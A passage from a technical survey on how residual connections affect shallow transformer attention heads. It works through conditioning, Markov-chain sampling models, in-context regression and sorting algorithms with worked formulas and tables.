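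One of their experiments casts doubt on that last assumption. Token Graying, a method they propose for use alongside residual connections, makes the singular values of the input more equal. In the larger ViT-Base, moderate settings raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.0% to 81.4%. The strongest setting improved conditioning the most, reducing the average condition number from 6.72 to 5.29 on a log scale, but accuracy was 81.0%, the same as without Token Graying.

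### One block or a deep stack

A one-layer model cubes the condition number at most once, while a stack without residual connections can do so at every layer. The gradients also depend on depth. Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, write out how a network's output changes with the attention weights $\theta_\ell$ in layer $\ell$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_\ell} = \Big[\prod_{i > \ell} (\hat K_i + I)(K_i + I)\Big]\,(\hat K_\ell + I)\,\frac{\partial\, \text{SA}_\ell}{\partial \theta_\ell}$$

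$K_i$ and $\hat K_i$ are the derivatives of layer $i$'s attention and MLP with respect to their inputs, and $\text{SA}_\ell$ is the attention output of layer $\ell$. Each $I$ comes from a residual connection. Removing the connections removes every $I$ and leaves a product of many badly conditioned matrices.

A one-layer model has no later layers, so the product is empty and the only $I$ left comes from the connection around the MLP. This argument therefore gives no reason to expect the connection around attention to make the attention weights easier to train in a one-layer model.

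The connection can still affect training in two ways. It changes the vectors that the MLP and the unembedding receive, and the argument about a single block applies to this effect. It also gives the token embeddings a gradient that doesn't pass through attention, although the analysis in *Cutting the Skip* leaves out embeddings and the unembedding.

*A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (2023) analyses one attention layer followed by a ReLU layer, first without a residual connection and then with one. Adding the connection leaves the gradients of the query, key and value matrices almost the same, apart from changes in which ReLU units are active. The main difference is in the gradient of $W_O$. The analysis without the connection also assumes that the initial $W_V$ maps each pattern in the data close to a particular vector. When the connection is added, this assumption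 applies to $W_V + I$ instead.

### Training without the connection

*Cutting the Skip* keeps the standard transformer design and changes only the initial weights. It takes a random matrix, computes its singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, and sets $W_V = cU$ and $W_O = cV^\top$ for some constant $c$. All the singular values of the product $W_V W_O$ are then equal, so its condition number is 1. It also chooses the initial query and key matrices so that each token attends mostly to itself. If each token's scores were nearly the same, attention would average over all tokens nearly equally, and the attention matrix would be close to rank one.

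At the start of training, each layer therefore passes on a rotated copy of each token's own vector. Liu and colleagues imitate the residual connection with a similar copying head, but here the model starts with the copying in place and doesn't have to learn it. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) describes an earlier version of the idea, which changes the attention computation itself so that each token initially favours its own position.

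Vision transformers without residual connections trained as fast as standard ones and classified images about as accurately when they used these initial weights and a second-order optimiser, which adjusts its steps using the curvature of the loss. After training without labels, they did better than standard models on dense prediction, which requires an output for every part of an image.

The method has trouble beyond 12 layers, according to Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*. They combine orthogonal initial weights with a second-order optimiser and adjust the sharpness of attention according to depth. Their 24-layer language model performed comparably to a standard one on eight tasks, with a small loss at full precision. (The optimiser may itself do some of the connection's work. Huang (2026), in *Muon as a Residual Connection*,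 argues this for one such method, but tests it only in two-layer linear networks.)

The 24-layer model kept much more of its accuracy when the researchers stored its activations with fewer bits. Very large outliers make this compression difficult. In an idealised calculation for a single layer, they show that mixing $d$ independent coordinates evenly brings the result close to a normal distribution and shrinks its excess kurtosis, a measure of outliers, in proportion to $1/d$. A residual connection prevents most of this shrinkage because it adds the original coordinate back, including its outliers.

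*Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) replaces softmax with an attention matrix that is always orthogonal, so attention alone cannot make the token vectors collapse. An orthogonal matrix has negative entries unless it only reorders the tokens, so the head's output can also lie outside the convex hull of its value vectors. We could therefore infer little from the method's success about what a softmax head can do without the residual connection.

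### Ease of training and power to represent

For deep models, experiments on vision transformers separate fairly well what an architecture can represent from what training can achieve. A 12-layer model without residual connections around attention did badly when trained from ordinary initial weights, but *Cutting the Skip* successfully trained models without any residual connections by changing only the initial weights and the optimiser. Neither change affects what an architecture can represent, so training must account for much of the original failure.

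This doesn't mean that models with and without the connection can represent the same functions. Mijoski and Karbevski point out that their results on MLPs still apply after successful training. No choice of initial weights would help the decoder that cannot count, either.

There is much less evidence for one-layer models. Some small models train well without the residual connection around self-attention, as Dong and colleagues' circle task and Bhattamishra and colleagues' decoders show. But the decoders kept their other residual connections, and neither experiment tested next-token prediction with a single causal attention layer.

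Makkuva and colleagues' task would be a good test, because one head can solve it almost perfectly without the residual connection. Both symbols stay common however long the sequence gets, so the head can attend to all copies of the current symbol. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, a score advantage of 5 gives those copies at least about 99% of the weight, and an MLP can then output the right probability.

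The missing experiment is to train matched one-layer, one-head models on these chains with and without the residual connection around attention, starting from both ordinary weights and weights that make each token attend to itself. The lowest possible losses are known, and both versions can come very close to them. If the model without the connection ended with a loss well above 0.545 on the first chain, the cause would be training, not a limit on what one head can represent.

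## Exact output formulas for one head without a residual connection

For some one-head models without a residual connection, a short formula gives the output for every prompt. We can then work out exactly what restoring the connection does, and the effect varies greatly between models. The connection gives every token at least a 50% chance of repeating in a model that samples each new token from its own prompt, but it changes nothing in a layer that performs linear regression.

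### Sampling from the prompt

Ildiz and colleagues study an attention-only model with one head, no residual connection and, at first, no information about position. They also assume that:

- $W_O W_V$ is the identity matrix, so the head averages the embeddings themselves;
- the unembedding inverts the embedding, so $W_U W_E = I$;
- the model uses the resulting scores directly as probabilities, without a final softmax.

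The OV table is then the identity matrix, and the probability that a token comes next is the total attention weight on its occurrences. These assumptions are strong, because the unembedding can invert the embedding only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000-dimensional vectors.

Let $i$ be the current token, $s_{ij}$ its score for token $j$ in the QK table, and $m_j$ the fraction of the prompt that consists of token $j$. Every occurrence of $j$ gets the same score, so the total attention weight on $j$ is proportional to $m_j e^{s_{ij}}$. Dividing each exponential by the sum over the whole vocabulary gives

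$$P(\text{next} = j) = \frac{m_j\,\pi_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k\,\pi_{ik}}, \qquad \pi_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The numbers $\pi_{ij}$ form the transition matrix of an ordinary Markov chain, which Ildiz and colleagues call the base chain. The head takes this chain's row for the current token, multiplies each entry by how often its token occurs in the prompt, and rescales the results to sum to one. They call this a context-conditioned Markov chain.

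With a vocabulary of three tokens and the prompt [1, 2, 1], the token frequencies are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the base row for token 1 is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), multiplying each entry by its token's frequency gives (0.133, 0.1, 0), which rescales to probabilities of about (0.57, 0.43, 0). Token 3 has the highest probability in the base row, but the model can't produce it because it doesn't appear in the prompt.

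Weights and base chains match one-to-one. For any transition matrix without zeros, setting $s_{ij} = \ln \pi_{ij}$ gives the right scores, and some query and key matrices produce them because the embeddings are linearly independent. Adding the same number to every score in a row does not change the softmax output, so Ildiz and colleagues exclude such changes. This leaves exactly one product $W_Q^\top W_K$ for each base chain. With $K$ tokens, the product and the chain each have $K(K-1)$ free parameters.

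These assumptions also make the loss convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum as Makkuva and colleagues' tied models did. Prompts that end in $i$ determine the ratio of $\pi_{ij}$ to $\pi_{ik}$ whenever $j$ and $k$ occur together in one of them. Given unlimited samples from such a model, gradient descent recovers the whole base chain if, for each token, the prompts ending in it together contain the whole vocabulary. With $n$ samples, the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly as $K^2/n$.

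The base chain differs from the chain that the model imitates. In Makkuva and colleagues' first task, a 1 follows a 0 with probability 0.2, and about 60% of the symbols in a long sequence are 0s. For the model to predict, after a 0, another 0 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.2, the base row must be proportional to (0.8/0.6, 0.2/0.4), which makes it (0.73, 0.27). The prediction is then right for long, typical sequences but wrong when the counts of 0s and 1s are unusual.

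### Absent tokens and collapse

A token absent from the prompt has $m_j = 0$, so the model gives it zero probability whatever the query and key matrices are. Given a one-token prompt, the model can therefore only repeat that token. This is an extreme case of the convex hull limit, because each value vector adds probability only to its own token.

Each generated token joins the prompt and makes its own recurrence more likely. Ildiz and colleagues analyse this for two tokens when both rows of the base chain are $(1-p,\ p)$ with $p$ below one half. The base chain alone would produce token 2 a fraction $p$ of the time forever. The attention model produces it less and less often. According to their theorem, its expected share after $t$ steps falls below

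$$t^{-q}, \qquad q = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.4$, $q$ is one third, so the share falls tenfold when the text becomes a thousand times longer.

Their proof relies on approximations, but another argument gives the same rate. It treats each token in the text as a cell that copies itself at random moments, at rate $p$ for token 2 and $1-p$ for token 1. The next copy is a 2 with exactly the probability in the model's formula. After a time $\tau$, the two populations have grown like $e^{p\tau}$ and $e^{(1-p)\tau}$. The number of 2s therefore grows like $t^{p/(1-p)}$, where $t$ is the length of the text, and their share shrinks like $t^{-q}$, up to a constant that depends on the prompt and on chance. If $p$ is one half, the populations grow at the same rate and the share settles at a random value.

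Token 2 keeps returning because its probability at step $t$ is at least of order $1/t$, and these probabilities add up to infinity. Two 2s in a row are much rarer. Ildiz and colleagues estimate their probability at $t^{-2q}$, which has a finite sum when $p < 1/3$. Even an endless text would then contain too few such pairs to recover token 2's row of the base chain. Consistent with this estimate, the number of pairs in their simulations grew faster than the logarithm of the text's length when $p$ was above $1/3$ and more slowly when it was below.

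They also generated 500 tokens from a random base chain with six tokens, starting from a prompt that contained all six. One token came to dominate the output, or two when they set the chance of any token following itself to zero. These runs suggest that collapse isn't limited to the two-token case, but the theorem doesn't cover six-token chains.

Positional embeddings change how much each occurrence counts. Ildiz and colleagues consider prompts of a fixed length and assume that the unembedding ignores the position vectors. The formula becomes

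$$P(\text{next} = j) \;\propto\; b_j\,\pi_{ij} \sum_{t\,:\,x_t = j} g_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The weight $g_t$ depends on that position, the current position and the current token, while $b_j$ depends on the candidate token and the current position. Suppose that in [1, 2, 1] the second position counts four times as much as each of the others, and that $b_j$ is the same for every token. The probabilities change from 57% and 43% to 25% and 75%. Word order now matters, but token 3 still has a probability of zero.

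### Restoring the connection to the sampling model

Since $W_U W_E = I$, the residual connection raises the current token's score by exactly 1 and leaves every other score unchanged. The scores now sum to 2, so they need halving to become probabilities:

$$P(\text{next} = j) = \frac12\,\frac{m_j\,\pi_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k\,\pi_{ik}} + \frac12\,[\,j = i\,].$$

The last term is one half for the current token and zero for all others. For [1, 2, 1], the probabilities become 0.79, 0.21 and 0. No setting of the query and key matrices can reduce the probability of repeating the current token below one half. Multiplying the head's output by a constant $c > 1$ would lower the last term's share of the total to $1/(1+c)$.

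With identity values, the connection has the same effect as extra attention to the current position:

$$x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j = 2\sum_j \frac{A_{ij} + [\,j = i\,]}{2}\;x_j.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are positions. The right-hand side is twice the output of a head that always gives at least half its weight to its own position. The simplified model therefore does not show what the connection does in most transformers, where the direct path and the OV table can hold different predictions for the same token.

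A residual connection doesn't let the model output tokens absent from the prompt, because the current token is already in the prompt. It doesn't prevent collapse either. In the two-token case, each token that the head draws now appears twice on average before the next draw. This doubles the growth rate of both tokens' counts, so the exponent $q$ stays the same. Pairs of 2s become common, because each 2 has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

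However, the loss is no longer convex. When the next token repeats the current one, the loss is $-\ln\frac{1+A}{2}$, where $A$ is the head's total weight on that token. With two tokens, this is a concave function of the score difference when $A$ is below about 41%, so the guarantee that gradient descent finds the right weights no longer follows.

### Ordinary outputs and values

*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) keeps the identity values but applies the usual softmax to the logits, and it takes the most probable token as the next one. For the prompt [1, 2, 1], the four versions of the model give:

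| Output | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as probabilities, no residual connection | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Scores as probabilities, with residual connection | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Softmax, no residual connection | 41.1% | 35.7% | 23.2% |
| Softmax, with residual connection | 65.5% | 20.9% | 13.6% |

Softmax gives the absent token a substantial probability. Without the residual connection, all the logits lie between 0 and 1, so no token can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as another. If the value matrices multiplied the head's output by 10, token 3's probability would fall to about 0.3%.

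Softmax doesn't change which token ranks highest, so a model that always outputs the most probable token still chooses one from the prompt. Restoring the residual connection without extra scaling puts the current token's logit above 1 and every other logit below 1, so the model repeats the current token forever, whatever the query and key matrices are.

The collapse theorem does not hold either, because softmax keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum. With two tokens, no residual connection, and $p = 0.4$, token 2's share settles at about 41%. If the head's output is 10 times as large, the share can settle near 0.005%, which is almost a collapse. Which token dominates can then depend on chance early in the text.

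With a free value matrix, the output is no longer restricted to tokens in the prompt. Attention to "Barack" can raise the score of "Obama" even if "Obama" hasn't occurred. Ildiz and colleagues suggest an intermediate step, in which each column of $W_U W_E$ is a probability distribution instead of a single 1, so each attended token would spread its weight over several possible next tokens. Restoring the residual connection would then add a bigram prediction instead of favoring repetition.

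The weighting by counts still applies after all these changes. In any softmax head without position information, repeating a token in the prompt boosts the output tokens that have high values in its column of the OV table. This leads to runaway repetition only if the token has a high value in its own column, or if a group of tokens have high values in each other's columns.

Ildiz and colleagues illustrate collapse with a GPT-2 answer that repeats one sentence over and over. GPT-2 has many layers, MLPs, residual connections and a softmax output. The repetition is consistent with reinforcement through copying, but it could have other causes, and the theorem doesn't predict how often it should occur.

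### One step of gradient descent

Removing softmax from attention allows another exact formula, for linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ examples, each with an input vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers and a label $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, sometimes with added noise. The hidden vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to predict the label of a new input, $x_q$. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model adapts to the prompt while its weights stay fixed.

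Each example is a single token, $(x_i, y_i)$. The last token is $(x_q, 0)$, with a zero in place of the unknown label, and the layer writes its prediction there. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights, so they can be negative and needn't sum to one. If $v_i$ is the $i$th example token and $v_q$ the last token, the head's output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_V v_i\,\big(v_i^\top W_K^\top W_Q v_q\big).$$

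Let $W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep only the input part of each token, and let $W_V$ keep only the label, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. Each example then gets the score $x_i \cdot x_q$ and contributes $\eta\,y_i$ times that score. The predicted label is

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

One step of gradient descent gives the same result. The squared-error loss is $\frac12\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, and its gradient at $w = 0$ is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore moves the estimate of $w$ from zero to $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The dot product of this estimate with $x_q$ is $\hat y$.

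For instance, suppose the input (1, 0) has the label 2, the input (0, 1) has the label −1, and the query is (1, −1). With $\eta = 1$, the scores are 1 and −1, and the prediction is $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) = 3$, which is correct for $w = (2, -1)$. A softmax head that averaged the two labels with the same scores would predict 1.64, and its prediction could not exceed 2 with any attention weights.

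In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues constructed weights of this kind for a layer with a residual connection. They then trained such layers from scratch, mostly on prompts with 10 examples of 10 numbers each. The trained layers had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions, even on inputs of a different size than those in training.

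Later papers prove that this is the best such a layer can do, with or without the residual connection. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) leave out the connection and don't let the head attend to the query token. They prove that when inputs and hidden vectors are drawn from a standard normal distribution, every set of weights with the lowest possible loss computes the one-step formula. This remains true for many nonlinear relations between inputs and labels.

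Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, include the connection and let the head see the query token. They prove that training with infinitely small steps, from suitable starting weights, reaches the lowest possible loss. If the inputs have covariance matrix $\Lambda$, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat y = x_q^\top \Big(\Lambda + \frac{1}{N}\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I\Big)^{-1} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i,$$

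where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of examples in the training and test prompts. The inverse matrix adjusts the step to the spread of the inputs. For standard normal inputs without noise and prompts of equal length, the step size in both papers works out as $1/(N+d+1)$.

With 40 examples and 20 input numbers, this layer's average squared error is 6.9, compared with 20 for always predicting zero. Ordinary least squares would have no error. The layer can't match it because least squares requires inverting a matrix computed from the prompt, while linear attention can only multiply and add.

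### A slot that starts at zero

The residual connection doesn't change the prediction here. With the connection, the final vector is $(x_q, 0)$ plus the head's output. The prediction is the last coordinate of that vector, so the connection adds zero to it. The connection adds $x_q$ only to the other coordinates, which don't affect the prediction.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, point out that the residual connection doesn't change the prediction of linear attention. The same reasoning applies to one layer with softmax, several heads or free value matrices, as long as no MLP follows and the prediction comes only from the empty slot. The layer makes identical predictions with and without the connection for every setting of the weights, so the losses and gradients are also identical and the connection has no effect on training.

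However, linear attention can't fully replace the residual connection, because no setting of its matrices passes the current token's vector on unchanged for all inputs. If we multiply every token by 2, that vector doubles, but the output of linear attention grows by a factor of 8 because each term contains a query, a key and a value. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) adds bias matrices to linear attention partly so that it can produce a skip connection.

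The residual connection matters again if the label slot doesn't start at zero. Von Oswald and colleagues also describe gradient descent from a starting matrix $W_0$, with $-W_0 x_q$ in the label slot. The connection adds the head's correction to this value, and reversing the sign of the sum gives the updated prediction. Without the connection, only the correction would remain.

A residual connection also matters when an MLP can read the coordinates that hold $x_q$. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett study tasks whose hidden vectors vary around a shared average $\beta^*$, so $\beta^* \cdot x_q$ is a good starting guess for the label, and the examples should only correct it. Their block has a residual connection around linear attention, followed by an MLP without its nonlinear function. The connection brings $x_q$ to the MLP, which computes the starting guess and adds the head's correction. The best such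 block performs one step of gradient descent from $\beta^*$ instead of from zero.

The improvement over attention alone depends as much on the residual connection as on the MLP, although it is presented as a benefit of the MLP. Without the connection, the MLP's two matrices only multiply the head's output, so they merge with the value and output matrices. The block can then compute exactly the same predictions as attention alone.

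Their theorem gives a lower bound on the resulting loss. For 40 examples, 20 independent standard normal inputs and no noise, the best squared error with a residual connection is 6.9, whatever the average hidden vector is. Without the connection, the best error is at least 32 higher when that average is 10 in every coordinate.

The researchers also trained six-layer GPT-2 models on these tasks. With an average of 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without them. With an average of zero, both losses were close to zero. This experiment confirms that the MLP matters in a deeper model, but it doesn't test the residual connection, because they didn't remove it.

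### Regression with softmax attention

Reading the prediction from an empty slot is still common. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) does this in a layer of linear attention with identity values, and *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) does it with softmax attention and no residual connection. The residual connection is therefore irrelevant with softmax too, but the one-step formula is harder to extend to softmax.

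He, Pan and colleagues (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, 2025) trained single softmax layers with free value matrices and a residual connection. After training, the value and output matrices passed on only the labels, as in the hand-built layer. With one head, the layer predicted a weighted average of the labels, giving more weight to examples whose inputs resembled the query. With two or more heads, it approximated one step of gradient descent and had a lower error than with one head.

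A pair of heads can do this by subtracting one average from another. If one head uses the scores $\omega\,x_i \cdot x_q$ for a small $\omega$, its attention weights are approximately

$$\frac1N\Big(1 + \omega\,(x_i - \bar x)\cdot x_q\Big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input in the prompt. The other head uses $-\omega$, and its value matrix has the opposite sign. The constant parts cancel, which leaves

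$$\frac{2\omega}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)\cdot x_q.$$

With suitable scaling, this is the one-step formula with the average input subtracted. He and colleagues found this arrangement in their trained models, with positive and negative heads whose value weights nearly summed to zero. The second head allows negative weights, which the residual connection can't do here because it adds nothing to the label slot.

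One softmax head is enough to approach the correct prediction if the prompt is extremely long and the inputs are normally distributed. Weighting such inputs by $e^{u \cdot x}$ shifts their average to $\Lambda u$, so the weighted average of the labels approaches $w \cdot \Lambda u$. If the query matrix produces $u = \Lambda^{-1}x_q$, the prediction approaches $w \cdot x_q$, the correct answer. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this kind of limit to apply results about linear attention to softmax attention.

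The exact formulas also predict some failures that softmax models don't fully share. Linear attention with a fixed step size roughly doubles its predictions when the number of examples in the prompt doubles, unless it divides by that number. Softmax makes that adjustment automatically, and He and colleagues' layers handled prompts longer than those in training.

The formula of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett is less robust to a change in the inputs. Doubling the example inputs makes its predictions about four times too large, even for long prompts. They found that large transformers with softmax and MLPs were more robust to such changes, especially when the training prompts also varied in this way.

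## How the output at each position is determined

To sort a list or continue a text, a model has to produce different outputs at different positions. Without a residual connection, one head can do that only if the positions have different queries or the mask lets them see different tokens.

### When two positions must agree

The head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = W_O \sum_{j \in \text{vis}(i)} A_{ij} W_V x_j$, where $\text{vis}(i)$ is the set of positions that $i$ can attend to. The keys and values come from the positions in $\text{vis}(i)$, so the output depends on $i$ only through the query $q_i$ and the set $\text{vis}(i)$. Two positions with the same query and the same visible set therefore get the same output, even if they hold different tokens.

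Without the mask and the positional embeddings, every position attends to the whole input, and equal tokens have equal embeddings. If positions $i$ and $k$ hold the same token, then $q_i = q_k$ and so $o_i = o_k$. Reordering the input reorders the outputs in the same way. If a permutation $\pi$ puts the vector $x_{\pi(i)}$ at position $i$, the query there becomes $q_{\pi(i)}$, and the sum runs over the same terms in a different order, so the new output is $o_{\pi(i)}$.

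The residual connection changes neither result, because equal tokens add equal vectors and each token's vector moves with it. An MLP doesn't change them either, because it applies the same function at every position. The residual connection only helps to separate different tokens. If two of them have the same query, the head gives them the same output, and the connection makes their outputs differ by $x_i - x_k$.

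To sort [7, 7, 2] in place, a model must output 2, 7 and 7 at the three positions. The first two positions both hold a 7 but need different outputs. Without a mask or position information, no single layer can do this, with or without a residual connection.

With a causal mask, the same token can produce different outputs at different positions, because later positions attend to more tokens. Without positional embeddings, the output at a position depends only on the current token and the proportion of each token up to and including that position. In "a b a b", the second and fourth positions both hold a "b", and the tokens they attend to are half "a" and half "b", so their outputs are identical.

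Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, write that one attention layer without positional encodings can't sort lists with duplicates, because it would have to track how many copies of a number it has written. Two partly sorted lists make this concrete:

| Input list | Sorted so far | Correct next number |
|---|---|---|
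| 2 2 7 | 2 2 | 7 |
| 2 2 2 7 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases, the input and the sorted part together contain four 2s, one 7 and one separator, and the current token is 2. The model must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so one answer is wrong. This argument only works if lists can have different lengths, because with lists of equal length, the model could work out how many numbers it has already written from the number of visible tokens.

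Position embeddings remove the obstacle by giving each position its own query. They also let the reweighted Markov chain and the lookup models account for order.

### Sorting by looking for the next larger number

All the trained models in this section have a residual connection. They show how a head and a direct path both contribute to the output, but only a test that removes the residual connection could show whether the head needs it.

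In January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained three small sorting models, each with one attention layer, one head, no MLP and no normalization. Each model uses 56-dimensional vectors and has about 15,000 parameters. One of the models, which has a causal mask, takes ten different numbers between 0 and 14, followed by a separator, and outputs the numbers in order. The current token is therefore the last number the model output, or the separator at the start.

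The trained head's QK table gives high scores only to numbers larger than the current one, and the smaller of these generally get higher scores. Its OV table copies, so each number mostly raises its own logit. If the current number is 3 and the list also contains 5, 9 and 12, the head attends mostly to 5 and the model writes 5. The model sorted all 3,003 possible sets of numbers correctly.

The rule is least reliable for large gaps. A list leaves out only five of the 15 numbers, so the next number is at most 6 higher than the current one. Only nine of the 3,003 sets contain a gap that large. For those gaps, the head attends more to the current number than to the correct next one. The model's loss was highest on a list made up of 0 and the numbers from 6 to 14. After the model writes 0, copying alone would favour a second 0 over the 6, yet the model gets the list right. Qi and Zhong suspect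 this is because all nine sets were in its training data.

Qi and Zhong don't say which weights make the correction. The direct path is a natural candidate, since it can lower the score of the current number whatever else is in the list. The OV table could also do it, if the larger numbers lower the score of 0. They analysed the QK and OV tables but did not measure the direct path separately or remove it.

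The direct path could contribute more than that. If a number below 14 is in the list, the next higher number is also there with probability 9/14, so a model that always outputs one more than the current number would be right at about 64% of those steps without any attention.

But the task doesn't require any of this. The model has only 17 different tokens, so vectors of 56 numbers are large enough to produce any QK and OV tables. If each number $a$ that is larger than the current one gets the score $-5a$, and everything else gets a score so low that its weight is negligible, the correct next number receives at least $1 - e^{-5}$, or 99.3%, of the attention. An OV table that copies will then output it. This head sorts every list correctly without a residual connection. Like the lookup models of Strobl and colleagues, it uses the current token only to set the attention weights.

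Bagiński and Kolly found the same rule in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, a project from the same month. Their one-layer attention-only model also sorts lists without duplicates. It attends to numbers in the unsorted list that are larger than the current one, and more strongly to those closest to it. The pattern was clearest with one head, and models with more heads learned more complicated algorithms. Bagiński and Kolly also trained models with no attention layer, which consist of the direct path alone.

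### Dividing the numbers between heads

A head that follows this rule must distinguish the next number from the one after it. If the current number is 10 and the list continues with 12 and 15, the head copies both, and the difference between their attention scores determines which one the model outputs. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, approximate each row of the QK table as a straight line that starts just above the current number and falls as the numbers increase. The difference in scores is then the slope of the line times the gap between the two numbers, which is 3 here, so a smaller gap needs a steeper slope to produce the same difference.

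Their standard model has one attention layer with two heads, no MLP, and layer normalization, and it sorts ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Early in training, both heads learned to copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the numbers into separate blocks, each copying only the numbers in its own blocks. A head can have steeper slopes within a small block than across the whole range. In line with this, the blocks were smaller when the training lists had smaller gaps, and the slope times the average gap stayed roughly constant.

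The variety of gaps also affected how the heads shared the work. With an average gap of about 5, the results were:

| Variance of the gaps in training | What the two heads do |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 6.8 | One head sorts, and the other has almost no effect |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copies, and the other weakly suppresses copying |
| 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads divide the numbers into blocks |

The suppressing head's OV table lowers the logit of whatever number the head attends to. In a model trained on lists with small gaps, Urdshals and Urdshals replaced this head's output with its average. Accuracy stayed the same and loss rose slightly, so the head was only making correct predictions more confident. They also trained a one-head model, which developed the usual QK and OV patterns, so the task doesn't require heads with different roles.

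As in Qi and Zhong's model, the two-head model performed worst on rare gaps. Its average loss was between 0.3 and 0.6 in the parts of the QK table that matter only for large gaps, and below 0.04 in the parts it used often.

Urdshals and Urdshals removed heads but not the direct path. The direct path probably contributes less here, because the number after the current one is in the list only 9 times out of 50, or 18%. A removal test would also be harder to interpret in this model than in Qi and Zhong's, because layer normalization rescales the sum of the direct path and the heads before the unembedding. Deleting the direct path would therefore also change the size of the heads' contributions.

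Gatmiry and colleagues provide further evidence that a second head can help. They mostly trained two-layer models, with MLPs and one head per layer, to sort 16 different numbers. In some of these models, removing the second attention layer did no harm, so only the first layer's head was needed to bring in information from other positions. That head spread its attention over several candidates, with an average of 3.6 tokens each receiving more than 4% of the weight, and later parts of the model selected one of them. These models failed on longer lists, where neighbouring numbers are closer together, and on runs of consecutive numbers.

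One-layer models with two heads did not have this problem. They sorted longer lists than those in training. All 20 models tested lost most of their accuracy when the researchers removed either head, even though each head was wide enough to sort the lists alone.

### A formula for the k-th number

Qi and Zhong's second algorithm finds any entry of the sorted list without first finding the earlier ones. They discovered it in a model that has no causal mask and sorts lists of one to ten digits in place, including lists with duplicates. Every position can attend to the whole list, so by the rule above, the model needs position embeddings to produce different outputs at positions that hold the same digit.

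Let the list be $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ and count positions from zero. The $k$-th number in the sorted list is the $x$ that maximises

$$f_k(x) = (k + 0.5)\,x + \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\ a_i - x).$$

Each term in the sum is zero until $x$ reaches $a_i$, and then falls by 1 for every step of $x$. The slope of $f_k$ is therefore $k + 0.5$ minus the number of list entries below $x$. It is positive while at most $k$ entries are below $x$, and negative once $k+1$ are, so $f_k$ peaks at the $k$-th number. The 0.5 prevents the slope from being zero, which would cause a tie.

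For the list [2, 7, 4], the values are:

| $x$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of $\min(0, a_i - x)$ | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −11 |
| $f_0(x)$ | **1** | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 | −7 |
| $f_1(x)$ | 3 | 3.5 | **4** | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | **9.5** | 9 |

The peaks are at 2, 4 and 7, which is the sorted list. The omitted digits (0, 1 and 9) all score lower than the peak in their row.

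One head can compute this formula because the formula is a weighted sum with one term per token. In the trained model, the OV column of each digit consists of two nearly straight lines that meet in a peak at that digit. The column of the start token, which comes before every list, is a rising line. At almost every position, the head attends about equally to the digits from 0 to 8, which gives the sum in the formula. The start token's attention relative to the digits rises almost linearly with $k$, which gives the term $(k+0.5)x$.

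For the middle position of [2, 7, 4], the ideal head gives the start token 1.5 times as much weight as each of the three digits (0.333 versus 0.222). The logits are the $f_1$ row of the table divided by 4.5, so the logit for 4 is 0.11 higher than the logits for 3 and 5. This margin shrinks for longer lists. At the last position of a list of ten, it can be as small as 0.026, so the OV table has to be scaled up to make the predictions confident.

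The trained model differs from the formula in two ways. It attends less to the digit 9, which makes little difference because $\min(0, 9 - x)$ is zero for every possible output. At the first position, where the correct output is the smallest number in the list, it attends more to small digits instead of equally.

The model made no mistakes in initial tests. Qi and Zhong then generated a million more lists and found two that it sorted wrongly. Given two 8s and eight 9s, it wrote only one 8. The formula's values for the second position are close in this case, at 12 for 8 and 11.5 for 9. Given one 0 and seven 9s, the model wrote 5 in second place. Here the formula gives 4.5 for 9 and only 2.5 for 5, so the trained curves must differ noticeably from the ideal ones.

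### What the formula leaves for the direct path

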